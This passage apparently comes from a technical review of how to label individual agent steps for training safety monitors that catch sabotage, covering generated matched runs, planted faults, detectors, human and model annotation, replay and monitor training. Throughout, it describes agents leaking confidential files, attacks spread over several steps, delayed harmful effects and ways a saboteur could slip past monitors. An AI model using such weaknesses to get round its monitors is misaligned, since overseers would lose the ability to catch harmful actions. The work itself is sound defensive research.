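The last row, the press kit, rules out a different shortcut: ignoring the prefix and treating every public folder as harmful. A monitor that did this could fit the first three rows but would get the last one wrong. When Zheng and colleagues added these harmless runs while keeping the number of training examples fixed, the F1 score rose from 69.2 to 75.2 on a benchmark of single actions, many of them from malicious tasks. But the shortcut didn't disappear. In an analysis of the final monitor's errors, 134 of 307 false alarms were on harmless uses of sensitive tools.

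Gu and colleagues make closer comparisons with 512 matched pairs, which they use to train StepSafe. GPT-5.6 writes a specification for an unsafe run, including the access policy and the step that will violate it. It then generates the run and a harmless twin. The twin keeps every record before the violation and changes one element at the violating step: a permission, a recipient, a fact about where something came from, or the action itself. In the report run, the twin could share the folder with the finance team instead of everyone. Neither run contains a refusal or warning that would reveal the label.

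Of the 512 pairs, 328 target mistakes the monitor was making on its training data, and 184 fill gaps in the types of violation covered.

Not every pair helps with resampling. If the twin changes a permission, the agent may take the same action in both runs, and the monitor then learns to check permissions rather than compare two actions. Gu and colleagues break the pairs down by origin and domain, but not by which element changed, so it is unclear how many pairs contain two different actions.

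The pairs also allow little visible preparation for the violation. Both runs are labeled "continue" on every shared step, but under the intervention window, the agent should ask as soon as the risk becomes visible, so the risk can't become visible before the violation. In the report run, it becomes visible at step 4, when the agent opens the salary file. If a pair split at step 5, step 4 would have to be labeled "ask" in one run and "continue" in the other, even though the records up to that point are identical.

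### Faults planted in ordinary runs

In another approach, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, take a successful run by a team of agents, corrupt the action at a randomly chosen step and let the team continue from there. If the run now fails, they label the corrupted step as the decisive error. If it still succeeds, they try another step. Together with real failures that they label by replay, this gives them more than 2,000 labelled runs.

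The original run and its corrupted copy also form a matched pair, since they are identical up to the fault. For sabotage, however, the test for keeping a run would have to be whether it caused harm, not whether the task failed. If someone replaced "share with the finance team" with "make public", the team would still get its report, so a test based on task failure would discard the run.

Chance can also produce wrong labels. Suppose half of the planted faults always cause failure and the other half have no effect, but one continuation in ten fails anyway. Out of 100 runs with a planted fault, 55 fail, but the fault did not cause five of those failures, so about 9 per cent of the labels are wrong. *Aegis* (2025), which also plants errors in teams of agents, reduces this risk by turning off random sampling and fixing the seed when it records the successful runs.

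A correctly planted fault may not be the decisive step under *AgenTracer*'s own definition, which lets the team continue from the corrected action. If someone improved the first action of a corrupted run, the team would probably go on to succeed, because it succeeded before and would have no reason to repeat an artificial fault. The definition would then select the first step instead of the planted fault. The stored label is more useful, but it marks where the researchers intervened.

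A fault can also go into the response an agent receives from a tool, as in *AgentCheck* (2026). This doesn't produce a label on an action, because the agent may cope with the bad response. Across five set-ups, agents passed an average of about 93 of 120 tests with a planted fault.

### Detectors in the environment

The generator in *Beyond Task Completion* adds a hazard to a working computer task and leaves the agent free to trigger it or not. The hazard may be a deceptive pop-up, a phishing page, a set of unrelated passwords or a malicious instruction in a document, for example. The user's request stays the same, and the agent can still complete it without triggering the hazard. A program checks for the forbidden event after every action. Checking only the final state would miss an agent that triggers the hazard and then restores the original state.

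Recording the step at which the detector first fires would give a step label at almost no extra cost. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of forbidden combinations of state and action, the label is

$$t^{\text{det}}=\min\{t : (s_t,a_t)\in\mathcal{H}\}.$$

This is a good source of labels for deferral, because it approximates the first harmful step without relying on a model to grade the steps. Nobody scripts the harmful action, so its wording and timing are the agent's own. If researchers can copy the environment, a detector could also provide labels for resampling. They would copy the computer's state before step 8, execute each proposed action in its own copy and record which ones trigger the detector.

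A detector marks the step where harm appears, which may come long after the step that prepared for it. In the report run, a detector that watches for public access to salary data fires at step 8 but not at step 5, when the agent copies the file into a private folder. The designer could add a rule against moving salary files, but it would also fire when the agent made a copy for a payroll employee who had asked for one.

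Delayed effects are worse because the detector can label a harmless action as harmful. Suppose the agent schedules a job at step 5 that publishes the folder a minute later, and the job runs while the agent is formatting charts at step 6. The detector fires after step 6, so it labels the formatting harmful and leaves the scheduling labeled harmless. Training on those labels would teach a deferral monitor to replace chart formatting. To avoid this, the detector would have to trace the change in permissions back to the command that caused it.

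Detectors also catch only the events that someone thought to list. If the agent emails the salary file to an outsider, a detector for public folders misses it, and the run enters the data labeled as harmless. *Beyond Task Completion* tests the programs that check task success against the starting state, a correct result and several plausible wrong results. A similar test for hazard detectors could include several routes to the same harm and some harmless actions that resemble it.

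### Clues left by the generator

A monitor trained on generated runs may learn to recognise the generator's style instead of what makes an action harmful. StepGen avoids one version of this problem because GLM-5.1 writes both the harmful and the harmless runs. The model's general style therefore doesn't separate them, whereas style could do so in METR's MALT data.

StepGen also leaves other clues, because it tells the agent in both safe continuations to recognise the risk and explain it. If the monitor can read that explanation, it can learn that an action is harmless when the agent mentions danger first. In deployment, most harmless actions come without such a warning, and a saboteur could add one to a harmful action. This would hurt resampling most, because the agent's candidates at step 8 might be two plain commands that differ only in who gets access. The twins in StepSafe are closer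 to that case.

An easy check is to remove information from the runs and test whether the monitor can still tell the harmful ones from their twins. If it can do so from the shared prefix alone, information about the label has leaked into the prefix. If it can do so from the agent's explanations with the tool calls removed, it has learned how the generator phrases a safe answer.

The position of the harmful step can also be a clue. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) plants each error at a step chosen uniformly at random, so a model gains nothing by always guessing the same position. But in Who&When, the set of failed runs by teams of agents, decisive errors tend to come early. The researchers therefore also build versions of their planted data with the errors concentrated in one third of the run. Attack data could use the same control, especially if the planner tends to put the harmful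 action near the end.

Another weakness is that in StepGen, the model that plays the agent also generates most of the tool results. A result may show that a folder is public when a real system would have refused the request, or a result at step 8 may contradict which files the model placed in the folder at step 5. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) documents similar problems in generated websites used to train agents. Invalid environments and incorrect updates to the website's state were the main causes of failure until the researchers verified the environments. After that, most remaining failures were the agent's own.

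If a simulated result is incorrect, the label on the next action may still be correct, since publishing a confidential folder is harmful whether or not the command succeeds. But a monitor reads the results as part of the prefix, so if they are always short, tidy and consistent, it isn't trained on the long error messages and irrelevant output of real systems. StepGen's second filter scores plausibility, but it uses GLM-5.1, which is also the simulator and may miss the same mistakes it makes in that role. StepSafe has a similar problem because it uses GPT-5.6 as author, generator and reviewer.

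### Attacks that never reach the training data

StepGen's rule of one anchor per plan keeps labels unambiguous by excluding ambiguous cases. If the planner marks both copying the salary file and publishing the folder as unsafe decisions, the plan fails. Suppose such a scenario yields a single-anchor plan one time in five. With three attempts, it is kept with probability $1-0.8^3$, or about 49 per cent, and every scenario kept has been rewritten to have one unsafe decision. The rule would therefore remove about half of these scenarios and change the rest.

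Some attacks with several actions can still be retained. The retained pool includes 893 records, about 8 per cent, whose failure mode is chaining an attack across tools. Steps after the anchor can also be labelled unsafe, but every step before it belongs to the prefix that the safe continuations share, and the plan treats those steps as safe. If the report run is retained with its anchor at step 8, the monitor is trained to treat copying the salary file as harmless. That training suits deferral under a first-harmful-step rule but is poorly suited to resampling at step 5.

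The monitor's errors are consistent with this gap. Of the 268 harmful cases that StepGuard missed in static tests, Zheng and colleagues attribute 47 to risk that developed over several steps. They don't report how often the monitor caught such cases, so the count doesn't show that the one-anchor rule caused the misses.

A generator can plant more than one harmful step in a run. *Aegis* can plan several errors in one run, each assigned to a particular agent, and uses the full set as the label. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that compound. For an attack spread across several actions, the generator could also test how the actions combine. With two planted actions, it would execute four versions of the run: both actions, each one alone, and neither. Comparing the outcomes would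 show whether both actions are needed or either is enough. The number of versions doubles with each additional action, so this is practical only for attacks with a few planted actions.

Selection also affects who is at fault in the retained records. All eight risk sources in StepGen's retained pool lie outside the agent, in places such as user instructions, tools and documents, and 63 per cent of the records involve hidden instructions in content that the agent reads. A monitor can often judge those cases by tracing an action back to an untrusted source, but there is no such source when an agent sabotages an honest request. StepSafe's categories include violations that originate with the agent, but the published growth figures for its matched pairs highlight pressure from stored memory and from other agents.

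### Transfer to runs that the generator did not write

The most relevant test of transfer uses 100 runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron-AIQ dataset, which Zheng and colleagues kept out of training and checked by hand. Half contain unsafe behaviour, a quarter expose the agent to an attack that it doesn't carry out, and a quarter are ordinary. StepGuard correctly judged 44 of the 50 unsafe runs and 38 of the 50 safe ones, or 82 per cent overall. Two other agent monitors scored 57 and 56 per cent.

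With 100 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for StepGuard is roughly 73 to 88 per cent, so StepGuard clearly learned something that carries over to another agent system. But the researchers labelled complete runs, so the test can't show whether the monitor flagged the right action. Many of the runs also come from staged attacks, so the test measures transfer from simulated runs to executed ones and provides little evidence about sabotage that an agent starts on its own.

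Zheng and colleagues also trained a version on only two of the eight sources of risk in *ATBench* and tested it on the other six. It reached 74.9 per cent accuracy, against 76.8 per cent for a version trained on all eight and 49.6 per cent for the untrained model. This suggests the training could help with new types of attack, although StepGen takes its risk categories from *ATBench*, so the training and test data are based on the same categories.

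Work on agents' mistakes comes closer to natural cases. The monitor from *AgenTracer* beat large commercial models on Who&When by up to 18 per cent, but its training data mixed planted faults with real failures, so the result can't be credited to planting. *StepFinder* (2026) is a purer example. It collected failures from teams of agents, then had a language model write new failed runs for the same tasks, each with a different root-cause step. This gave 1,564 training runs for one part of Who&When and 2,604 for the other. *StepFinder* did only slightly better than random guessing on the short runs in the comparison by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, though with an encoder it wasn't designed for.

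## Labelling finished trajectories by people, models and replay

A generated run with a planted fault comes with the fault's step number. Most recorded runs and all real incidents lack this label, so someone has to find the harmful step afterwards. People or a language model can read the run, or researchers can test its actions by replay.

### Reading by people

People had already labelled individual steps in mathematics: PRM800K, which OpenAI researchers released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human judgements on single steps of solutions written by a language model. A reader can usually judge a line of algebra from the problem and the lines above it. An agent's actions are harder to judge because the evidence may not be in the recorded trajectory. When a web-browsing agent in Who&When returned no answer, the annotators had to visit the websites to find out whether the information was missing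 or the agent had overlooked it.

Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the 184 failed runs in that dataset. The experts divided the runs equally. For each run, they named the agent most responsible, the step and the reason, and noted any doubts. They then discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, and finally each expert checked another's work. The three spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. They had doubts about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and some disagreements remained until the discussion.

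Under the guideline for this work, annotators must choose an agent to blame even if none made an obvious mistake, and the step they label must belong to that agent. In attacks that involve several agents, this choice affects which step gets the label. If one agent copies the salary file and another publishes the folder, the label goes on the copying or the publishing step depending on which agent the annotator blames.

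Labelling takes less time when reviewers answer a narrower question. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers took about 8 to 12 minutes per run to check the work of industrial agent teams for hallucinations. In that time they also marked the step where the hallucination began and whether it was in the agent's reasoning, its action, the result or the response. They didn't have to work out whether a different action would have saved the run.

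### How often annotators choose the same step

People agree much more readily on whether a run failed than on where it failed. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students judged runs by computer-use agents and, in each failed run, marked the root-cause step and the first step where the failure became visible. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the agent had completed the task in 89 to 99 per cent of runs, but those figures don't cover the choice of step.

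*LongRCA Bench* (2026) measures how often annotators agree on the step. Twenty-two computer-science students looked for the root cause of failures in long runs, after practising on 100 of them. On the 294 runs with more than one annotator, pairs chose exactly the same step 40.3 per cent of the time. Allowing a difference of five steps raises this only to 50.3 per cent, and 38.1 per cent of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. So most of the disagreement was about which event caused the failure, rather than exactly where a mistake began.

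The agreement rate of 0.403 puts a rough upper limit on how often a single label is correct. Suppose each run has one true root cause, and two annotators are equally likely to find it, independently of each other. They agree whenever both find it, so on average each can find it in at most $\sqrt{0.403}$, or about 63 per cent, of runs. The limit is lower if they sometimes choose the same wrong step.

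(Labels this noisy can still be good enough to compare methods. *LongRCA Bench* redrew the labels for those 294 runs 10,000 times from the annotators' answers, and with one model the same method had the highest step accuracy every time.)

Other studies report much better agreement, usually as a kappa. If annotators agree on a share $p_o$ of cases and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

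Annotators who each pick one step out of fifty will rarely agree by chance, so kappa for a step's location should be close to the raw agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical error, with agreement of 0.91 on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, but 0.674 on longer runs with more code. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents, with over 63,000 steps. Two people labelled each failed run, and their kappas range from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels.

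Length and subject probably explain part of the gap between these results and *LongRCA Bench*. The procedure may explain another part, because in both studies with high agreement a model proposed labels before the people decided. Two annotators who start from the same draft can agree without either having found the step. Suppose two people would agree on 40 per cent of runs without a draft, and each independently accepts the draft unexamined on 70 per cent of runs. Both would then accept it on 49 per cent of runs and so agree on those. If they agree on 40 per cent of the rest, their total agreement is 69 per cent, though neither has become better at finding the step.

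*TRAJDEBUG* addresses this worry by reporting how often each model's proposed step matched the final majority label. But a high match rate could mean either that the draft was good or that the annotators deferred to it. It would be more informative to have people label a random part of the data without a draft and compare those labels with the rest.

### Model labels with a second check

Gu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to mark the intervention window in each unsafe run, and a second model to check each label against the prefix. The labelling model first checks whether the benchmark's "unsafe" verdict is justified, then places the window. It returns one entry for every agent action. User messages and tool results serve only as context, so a malicious request followed by a refusal doesn't count as a violation. The researchers also instruct the model never to obey anything written in the run.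 This is sensible because many of these runs contain planted instructions that might redirect the labelling model as well as the agent.

If the labelling model finds a run ambiguous, it has to return "continue" for every action. Gu and colleagues exclude runs with unsupported verdicts from their timing measures. Training a monitor on the labels without that filter would teach it to treat every action in an ambiguous run as harmless.

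Lin and colleagues relied more on people. They wrote separate labelling rules for each of four benchmarks. A language model drafted the hazard labels, and two people reviewed them independently. Such rules should work best where the attacker's goal is known in advance, because they can specify the tool call that would achieve it. The main text does not report how often the reviewers agreed with each other or with the model.

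The procedure in *Agent MechSuits* starts with a keyword search of the commands for known malicious patterns and for refusals. The researchers turn the results into instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which draft the labels, and people review every label. The researchers also add harmless steps that imitate the syntax of attacks, to stop the monitor from just learning the keywords. These steps don't help with attacks that use ordinary commands. Copying a salary file looks like copying any other file, so the reviewers would have to notice it without help from the keywords.

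The same work gives some idea of how often models mislabel steps. When judging single steps, Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the final labels on 7, 17 and 14 per cent of test steps for the three agents. Gemini 3 Pro disagreed on 4, 10 and 10 per cent, and GPT-5.2 on 32, 51 and 38 per cent. These aren't error rates for the drafts, since the judges used a different prompt. The test also leaves out preparatory steps, which are the hardest to label, so disagreement over complete attack runs would probably be higher.

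Finding the single decisive step in a long run is harder still. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o an entire log from the hand-built team at once, it named the right step about 4 per cent of the time and came within five steps 43 per cent of the time. A person who trusted it would therefore have 11 steps to read instead of about 50. In the more recent comparison by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, a prompting method called ErrorProbe raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 21.8 per cent on the long runs and 38.6 per cent on the short ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may do considerably better.

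Researchers often report agreement between models as well. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model and a person answer the same questions about each step. Two models agreed on 91 per cent of labels, with a kappa of 0.82, which implies that they would have agreed on half by chance. But two models can agree on a wrong label, for example if both pick the step with the most prominent error message as the cause when the actual cause came earlier.

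Format checks are weaker evidence that labels are correct. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), one instance of Claude labelled each failed run. Every record passed an automatic check of its fields, but Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 records, medium for 55 and low for two. Labelling stopped after 96 records because the budget ran out.

### What a correlation of 0.982 can detect

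Gu and colleagues test their step labels by comparing them with the benchmarks' whole-trajectory labels. For each of 14 monitors they compute two scores. Let $U$ be the share of safe runs that a monitor never flags, $R$ the share of unsafe runs that it flags at any point, and $R_h$ the share that it flags no later than the last preventable step $h$. The scores are

$$J = R+U-1, \qquad J_h = R_h+U-1.$$

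Only $J_h$ uses the step labels. The two scores have a correlation of 0.982 across the 14 monitors, and Gu and colleagues conclude that their harm steps agree with the benchmarks' labels.

This is a weak test of whether the step labels mark the right step, because labels chosen without looking at the run would score higher than the real ones. If the last action of every unsafe run were marked as $h$, every flag would come in time, so $R_h$ would equal $R$ for every monitor and the correlation would be exactly 1.

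The difference between the scores, $R-R_h$, is the share of unsafe runs that a monitor first flags after $h$. If the labels came much too early, many good alarms would count as late and this difference would grow. It is at most 2.3 percentage points for 12 of the 14 monitors, which is useful evidence against labels that come far too early, the error Gu and colleagues had in mind. The difference can't rule out labels that come too late. In the report run, for example, a monitor that first flags step 5 gets the same credit whether the label is on step 6, 8 or 10.

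The shared term $U$ also raises the correlation, since monitors differ a lot in how many safe runs they leave alone and those differences enter both scores. The test doesn't involve the first sign of risk or the boundary. Gu and colleagues call the opening of the window subjective, and argue that $h$ is less subjective because an irreversible action fixes it.

Someone has to examine the marked step to find out whether it is the right one. People could label a random sample of runs without seeing the model's answer, or researchers could replace the marked action and run the agent again.

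### Replay

Replay tests an action by its effect. Researchers restore the state of the computer just before step $t$, put a harmless action $\tilde a_t$ in place of the recorded one, and let the agent continue to the end. They do this $m$ times. If $Z_j$ is 1 when the $j$-th continuation ends in harm and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated risk after the replacement is

$$\hat H(s_t,\tilde a_t)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} Z_j .$$

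Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method that Zhang and colleagues mention as a forerunner, similarly scores a step in a mathematics solution by how often new continuations from that step reach the right answer.

This is close to ideal for deferral, provided the replacement comes from the trusted model that would take over in practice. The difference $\hat H(s_t,a_t)-\hat H(s_t,\tilde a_t)$ then estimates what deferring at that step would gain. It accounts for the possibility that the agent tries again, which someone reading the record can only guess at. But the estimate depends on the replacement. At step 8 of the report run, for example, the run may continue differently after sharing the folder with the finance team than after asking the user for instructions.

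The price rises with the square of the run's length. In a run of 24 steps, replacing the first action means generating 24 actions (the new one and 23 more), replacing the second means generating 23, and so on. One pass over every step takes

$$24+23+\dots+1 = 300$$

actions, and eight passes take 2,400. For a run of 100 steps, eight passes take 40,400.

Eight continuations per step give only a rough estimate of risk. The standard error of an estimated risk $H$ is $\sqrt{H(1-H)/8}$, which reaches 0.18 when $H$ is 0.5. The recorded action needs its own continuations too, because harm in this run doesn't mean that harm always follows that action. If it also gets eight, the standard error of the difference between the two risks can be as high as 0.25. To reduce the standard error of a single risk to 0.05, researchers would need 100 continuations per step, or 30,000 actions for the run of 24 steps.

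Testing many steps also produces false leads. Suppose the risk is 0.7 and replacing any of 20 routine actions does not change it. For each action, there is about a 6 per cent chance that three or fewer of the eight continuations end in harm, which would look as though the replacement had roughly halved the risk. If the tests are independent, there is a 70 per cent chance of at least one false lead among the 20. Retesting the few most promising steps with new continuations is a remedy that takes little extra compute.

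Replay also requires an environment that researchers can restore. They can easily copy the files and permissions in a container, but they can't take back an email or return a live website to last month's state. They may therefore be unable to replay incidents on real systems unless someone rebuilds those systems in a simulation.

### Searching by halves

If the risk jumps at one step and stays high, researchers can find that step without testing every one. They keep the recorded run up to the middle and let the agent continue from there eight times. If most continuations end in harm, the jump came in the first half, and otherwise it came in the second. They then divide that half the same way. A run of 24 steps needs four or five such tests, which take between 184 and 768 generated actions in total. Late jumps take the fewest because the continuations are short.

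The saving makes the search less reliable, because one wrong test result sends it permanently into the wrong half. Suppose the risk jumps from 0.1 to 0.7, and a test counts the risk as high when at least four of eight endings are harmful. Each test at a point after the jump is then wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If the jump comes early, the search makes four such tests, so about one search in five goes wrong.

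(Zhang and colleagues also tested something they call binary search, but no agent runs again in it. A model reads part of the log and guesses which half contains the mistake. This avoids the cost of new actions and also the evidence they would provide.)

Spread attacks raise the risk more than once, so the assumption of a single jump fails. In the report run, the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.7 when the agent copies the salary file and from 0.7 to 1 when it publishes the folder. A search that required at least four of the eight endings to be harmful would usually stop at step 5, and one that required all eight would usually stop at step 8. Neither would show that the risk rose twice. The risk can also fall again, for instance if the agent deletes the copied file and later makes another, and the search may then pick a rise that no longer mattered.

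Replacing half of the actions with harmless ones, instead of cutting the run short, doesn't solve this. In the report run, replacing either steps 1 to 5 or steps 6 to 10 prevents the leak, so the search will find one needed step and miss the other, whichever half it follows. If the two halves instead contained interchangeable steps, either of which was enough for the attack, replacing one half would leave the harm in place, and the search couldn't tell which half to search next. For attacks spread across several steps, it is safer to have a reader pick a few candidate steps and then test them in combination.

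### Costs side by side

The first four rows of the table come from published work, and the token counts are for the long runs in Who&When. The last two rows apply the arithmetic above to a run of 24 steps with eight continuations per test.

| Method | Cost of one run | Cost of 1,000 runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People looking for a hallucination (*Beyond Final Answers*) | 8–12 minutes | 130–200 hours | confusing a tool's failure with an invented fact |
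| Experts looking for the decisive step (Zhang and colleagues) | about 27 minutes | about 460 hours | blaming different events |
| Model reading the log once (Zhang and colleagues) | 17,106 tokens | 17 million tokens | right area, wrong step |
| Model judging step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 87,720 tokens | 88 million tokens | stopping at a mistake that didn't matter |
| Replay, searching by halves | 184–768 actions | 0.2–0.8 million actions | missing all but one part of a spread attack |
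| Replay of every step | 2,400 actions | 2.4 million actions | chance differences between steps |

Actions take more compute than the table suggests, because an agent reads its prefix before each one. If all steps are equally long, a model that labels a 24-step run in one pass reads 24 steps' worth of text. A model that judges every action from its own prefix reads about 300. In a full replay, the agent reads about 39,000, roughly 1,600 times as much as in the single pass. Storing and reusing the processed prefix would reduce the compute considerably, but replay would still need by far the most, even without counting the time the commands take to run.

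Replay makes most sense as a check. A model could label every run, people could read the runs it labels with low confidence, and replay could test the marked action in a random sample of runs. Testing one action at step 8 of a 24-step run with 100 continuations takes 1,700 actions, fewer than a rough pass over the whole run would take.

### Labelling part of the data

Few teams can label every step of every run, and the choice of what to label affects what the data can be used for. Zhang and colleagues ran their hand-built team on only 30 randomly chosen tasks from one of their two sources because the long logs were so hard to annotate. Random selection makes the dataset smaller without changing its mix of easy and hard cases, whereas a limit on length changes that mix. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* limited length for one of its sources, and the eight runs from that source are mostly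 short.

Labelling only the steps that an existing monitor flags saves work, since most other steps are harmless, but it hides the harmful steps that the monitor misses. For example, 1,000 runs of 24 steps might include 100 attacks with one harmful step each, and the monitor might flag 80 of those harmful steps. The people labelling would never see the other 20, so the monitor would appear to catch everything. Adding a random 2 per cent of the unflagged steps would hardly help, because it would turn up only 0.4 of the 20 on average.

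Whole-trajectory labels solve most of this problem. They identify the 100 attacks, including 20 in which nobody has found a harmful step yet. Reading those 20 runs in full covers 480 steps, or 2 per cent of the total, including every harmful step that the monitor missed. Nobody needs to read the 900 runs labelled harmless, as long as those labels are correct.

However steps are selected for examination, unexamined steps need their own label. If the file format allows only 0 and 1, they tend to end up as 0, and training then treats them as harmless.

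### Setting doubtful cases aside

Most of these procedures drop cases that the labellers can't settle. *LongRCA Bench* removed 60 of 1,200 runs in its last check, some because they were ambiguous and others because their labels were invalid or poorly supported. Gu and colleagues set aside steps without a defensible label, and *Agent MechSuits* leaves out preparatory steps. *TRAJDEBUG* keeps a label only if two of three annotators agree. This rule drops few runs when agreement is high, but if each annotator found the true step 63 per cent of the time and no two made the same mistake, about 30 per cent of runs would have no majority label.

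This is reasonable because a wrong label can do more damage in training than a missing one, and because it's unfair to penalise a monitor for misjudging a step that careful readers can't agree on. But agents in use also take doubtful actions, and the monitor has to score those too. They are often the steps that matter for deferral, such as copying a confidential file for a reason that may or may not be honest.

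The effect on a deferral threshold can be large. Suppose 5 per cent of the steps in honest runs are doubtful in this way. At a given threshold, the monitor flags 1 per cent of clear steps and 30 per cent of doubtful ones. On cleaned data it appears to flag 1 per cent of harmless steps, or 0.24 per run of 24 steps. In use it would flag

$$0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.30\approx0.0245,$$

or about 0.59 per run. A team that had set its threshold on the cleaned data would spend its deferral budget more than twice as fast as planned.

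Dropping doubtful cases biases detection rates in the same way. If a monitor flags the harmful step in 90 per cent of clear attacks and 50 per cent of doubtful ones, and one attack in five is doubtful, the true rate is 82 per cent, but a test on only the clear cases would give 90 per cent. Long runs are probably over-represented among the dropped cases, since agreement on them was lower in *TRAJDEBUG*, and an attack spread over several steps has more room in a long run.

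Once someone has read the doubtful cases, keeping them in a separate file takes almost no extra work. The file should include each annotator's choice and the reason for the doubt, because different doubts call for different treatment. If two people chose steps 5 and 8 because they understood the rule differently, a clearer rule will resolve the disagreement. If the prefix doesn't show whether the agent had permission to copy a file, no rule can resolve the doubt, and the monitor should learn to give an intermediate score.

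## Training monitors on step labels

Before training, a labelled run has to be split into one example per labelled action. Each example contains only the task, the prefix and the proposed action.

### One example per prefix

If only step 8 counts as harmful, the report run becomes ten examples. The third, labeled harmless, contains the task, the first two steps with their results, and the proposal to create a report folder. The eighth, labeled harmful, contains the task, steps 1 to 7, and the proposal to make the folder public.

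For the first stage of StepSafe's training, Gu and colleagues took 2,402 examples from 1,291 runs. Each example pairs the monitor's input with the answer it should learn to write. The answer contains a few dozen words of reasoning, a verdict (continue, ask or stop) and nine other fields, such as the type of harm.

Examples from the same run overlap heavily, since the tenth example contains almost everything in the ninth. If one goes into the training data and the other into the test data, a monitor can score well on the test by recognising the run. Gu and colleagues therefore kept all of a run's examples on the same side of the split. *Agent MechSuits* kept all runs of a task on the same side, which is stricter, because two runs of one task can look much alike.

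### Why harmless steps swamp harmful ones

Suppose a dataset has 100 attacks with one harmful step each and 100 honest runs, all 24 steps long. Half of the runs are attacks, but only 100 of the 4,800 steps are harmful. A monitor that labels every step harmless would be right 97.9 per cent of the time.

The standard loss for such data is binary cross-entropy. If $p_i$ is the monitor's score for example $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful step and 0 for a harmless one, the loss is

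$$L=-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

For each example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the monitor's logit (its score before the logistic function) is $p_i-y_i$. Early in training, when all predicted probabilities are near 0.5, a harmless example lowers the logit about as much as a harmful one raises it. Because there are 47 times as many harmless examples, the probabilities tend to fall for all examples until they average about 0.02.

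With enough data, a monitor trained with this loss learns the true probability $q$ that a step is harmful, which is a good score for deferral. The problem comes from turning that score into a verdict with a threshold of one half. A step with a 20 per cent chance of being harmful falls below the threshold, even though it is nearly ten times as likely to be harmful as the average step here. Monitors that write their verdict as text have this threshold built in, because they normally give the more likely answer.

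The usual remedy is to multiply the loss on harmful examples by some weight $r$. The ideal score then becomes

$$p^*=\frac{rq}{rq+1-q}.$$

With $r=47$, the two classes have equal total weight, and a step with a 5 per cent chance of being harmful scores 0.71. A higher $q$ still gives a higher $p^*$, so the order of the steps doesn't change. In the ideal case, reweighting therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold, and a team that sets its deferral threshold on honest runs after training would defer the same steps with or without it. But reweighting does matter for a monitor that writes verdicts, and in real training, where a model has limited capacity and the weights influence which mistakes training corrects. Repeating harmful examples or dropping harmless ones has much the same effect as reweighting, though dropping examples also discards information about ordinary work.

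Gu and colleagues tried several versions of supervised training on the same four-billion-parameter model. They count an unsafe run as missed if the monitor hasn't intervened by the last preventable step. Their combined score is again $J$, which rises when a monitor flags more unsafe runs or fewer safe ones. A perfect monitor scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores its input scores 0.

| Supervised training data | Labelled steps | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs never flagged | $J$ |
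|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected steps | 2,400 | 35.4 | 81.8 | 46.2 |
| All steps, one example per step | 22,000 | 67.1 | 86.3 | 24.5 |
| As above, with fewer harmless steps | 6,500 | 38.7 | 79.2 | 40.1 |
| All steps, one example per run | 22,000 | 31.5 | 70.7 | 44.6 |

The monitor missed almost twice as many unsafe runs when it was trained on nine times as many step labels. Gu and colleagues point out that "continue" was the right answer for 85 per cent of the examples in the larger set. That can't fully explain the result, because it was already the right answer for 80 per cent of the selected steps. The selected harmless steps may have been more informative, for instance because they looked suspicious, while the rest mostly added obvious cases. Removing harmless steps did recover most of the lost performance.

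### StepGuard's two stages of training

Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard, also a four-billion-parameter model, on data from StepGen, their generator of matched runs. In the first stage, it learned from 3,000 demonstrations, balanced between finished runs and single proposed actions, and between safe and unsafe cases. GPT-5.4 used the stored labels to write an example answer for each, and the researchers discarded answers that contradicted the labels.

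In one of their ablations, adding labels on intermediate prefixes while holding the number of examples fixed raised average accuracy on three whole-run benchmarks from 80.4 to 83.8 per cent. Learning where the risk begins thus seems to help a monitor judge complete runs too. For deferral, comparing the same two monitors on single steps would be more useful.

After this stage, StepGuard correctly classified 91.1 per cent of unsafe cases but only 69.3 per cent of safe ones. This is the opposite of the error Gu and colleagues saw when they used all their steps. The even mix of safe and unsafe training examples may partly explain it, because a monitor trained on that mix learns a far higher rate of unsafe cases than ordinary runs contain.

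In the second stage, Zheng and colleagues trained the monitor on 4,000 more examples with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The monitor answered each example eight times. An answer earned half a point for the right verdict and another half for also naming the right source of risk. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average of the eight rewards, and divides by their standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

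Their version, Balance-GRPO, multiplies each advantage $A$ by two weights:

$$A'=c\,\omega\,A.$$

The weight $c$ is larger for the class with fewer examples in the batch. The weight $\omega$ equals 1 for the class the monitor currently judges more accurately and roughly 1 plus twice the accuracy gap for the other, up to a limit. At the start of this stage the gap was 21.8 points, so if the aim is equal accuracy, $\omega$ is about 1.4 for safe examples. It falls towards 1 as the gap closes.

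The table gives percentages of correct verdicts.

| Training after the demonstrations | All cases | Safe cases | Unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 75.3 | 88.3 |
| GRPO with 70 per cent safe examples | 81.4 | 84.5 | 76.2 |
| GRPO with fixed weights of 1.5 (safe) and 0.5 (unsafe) | 81.8 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| Balance-GRPO | 82.2 | 78.4 | 86.4 |

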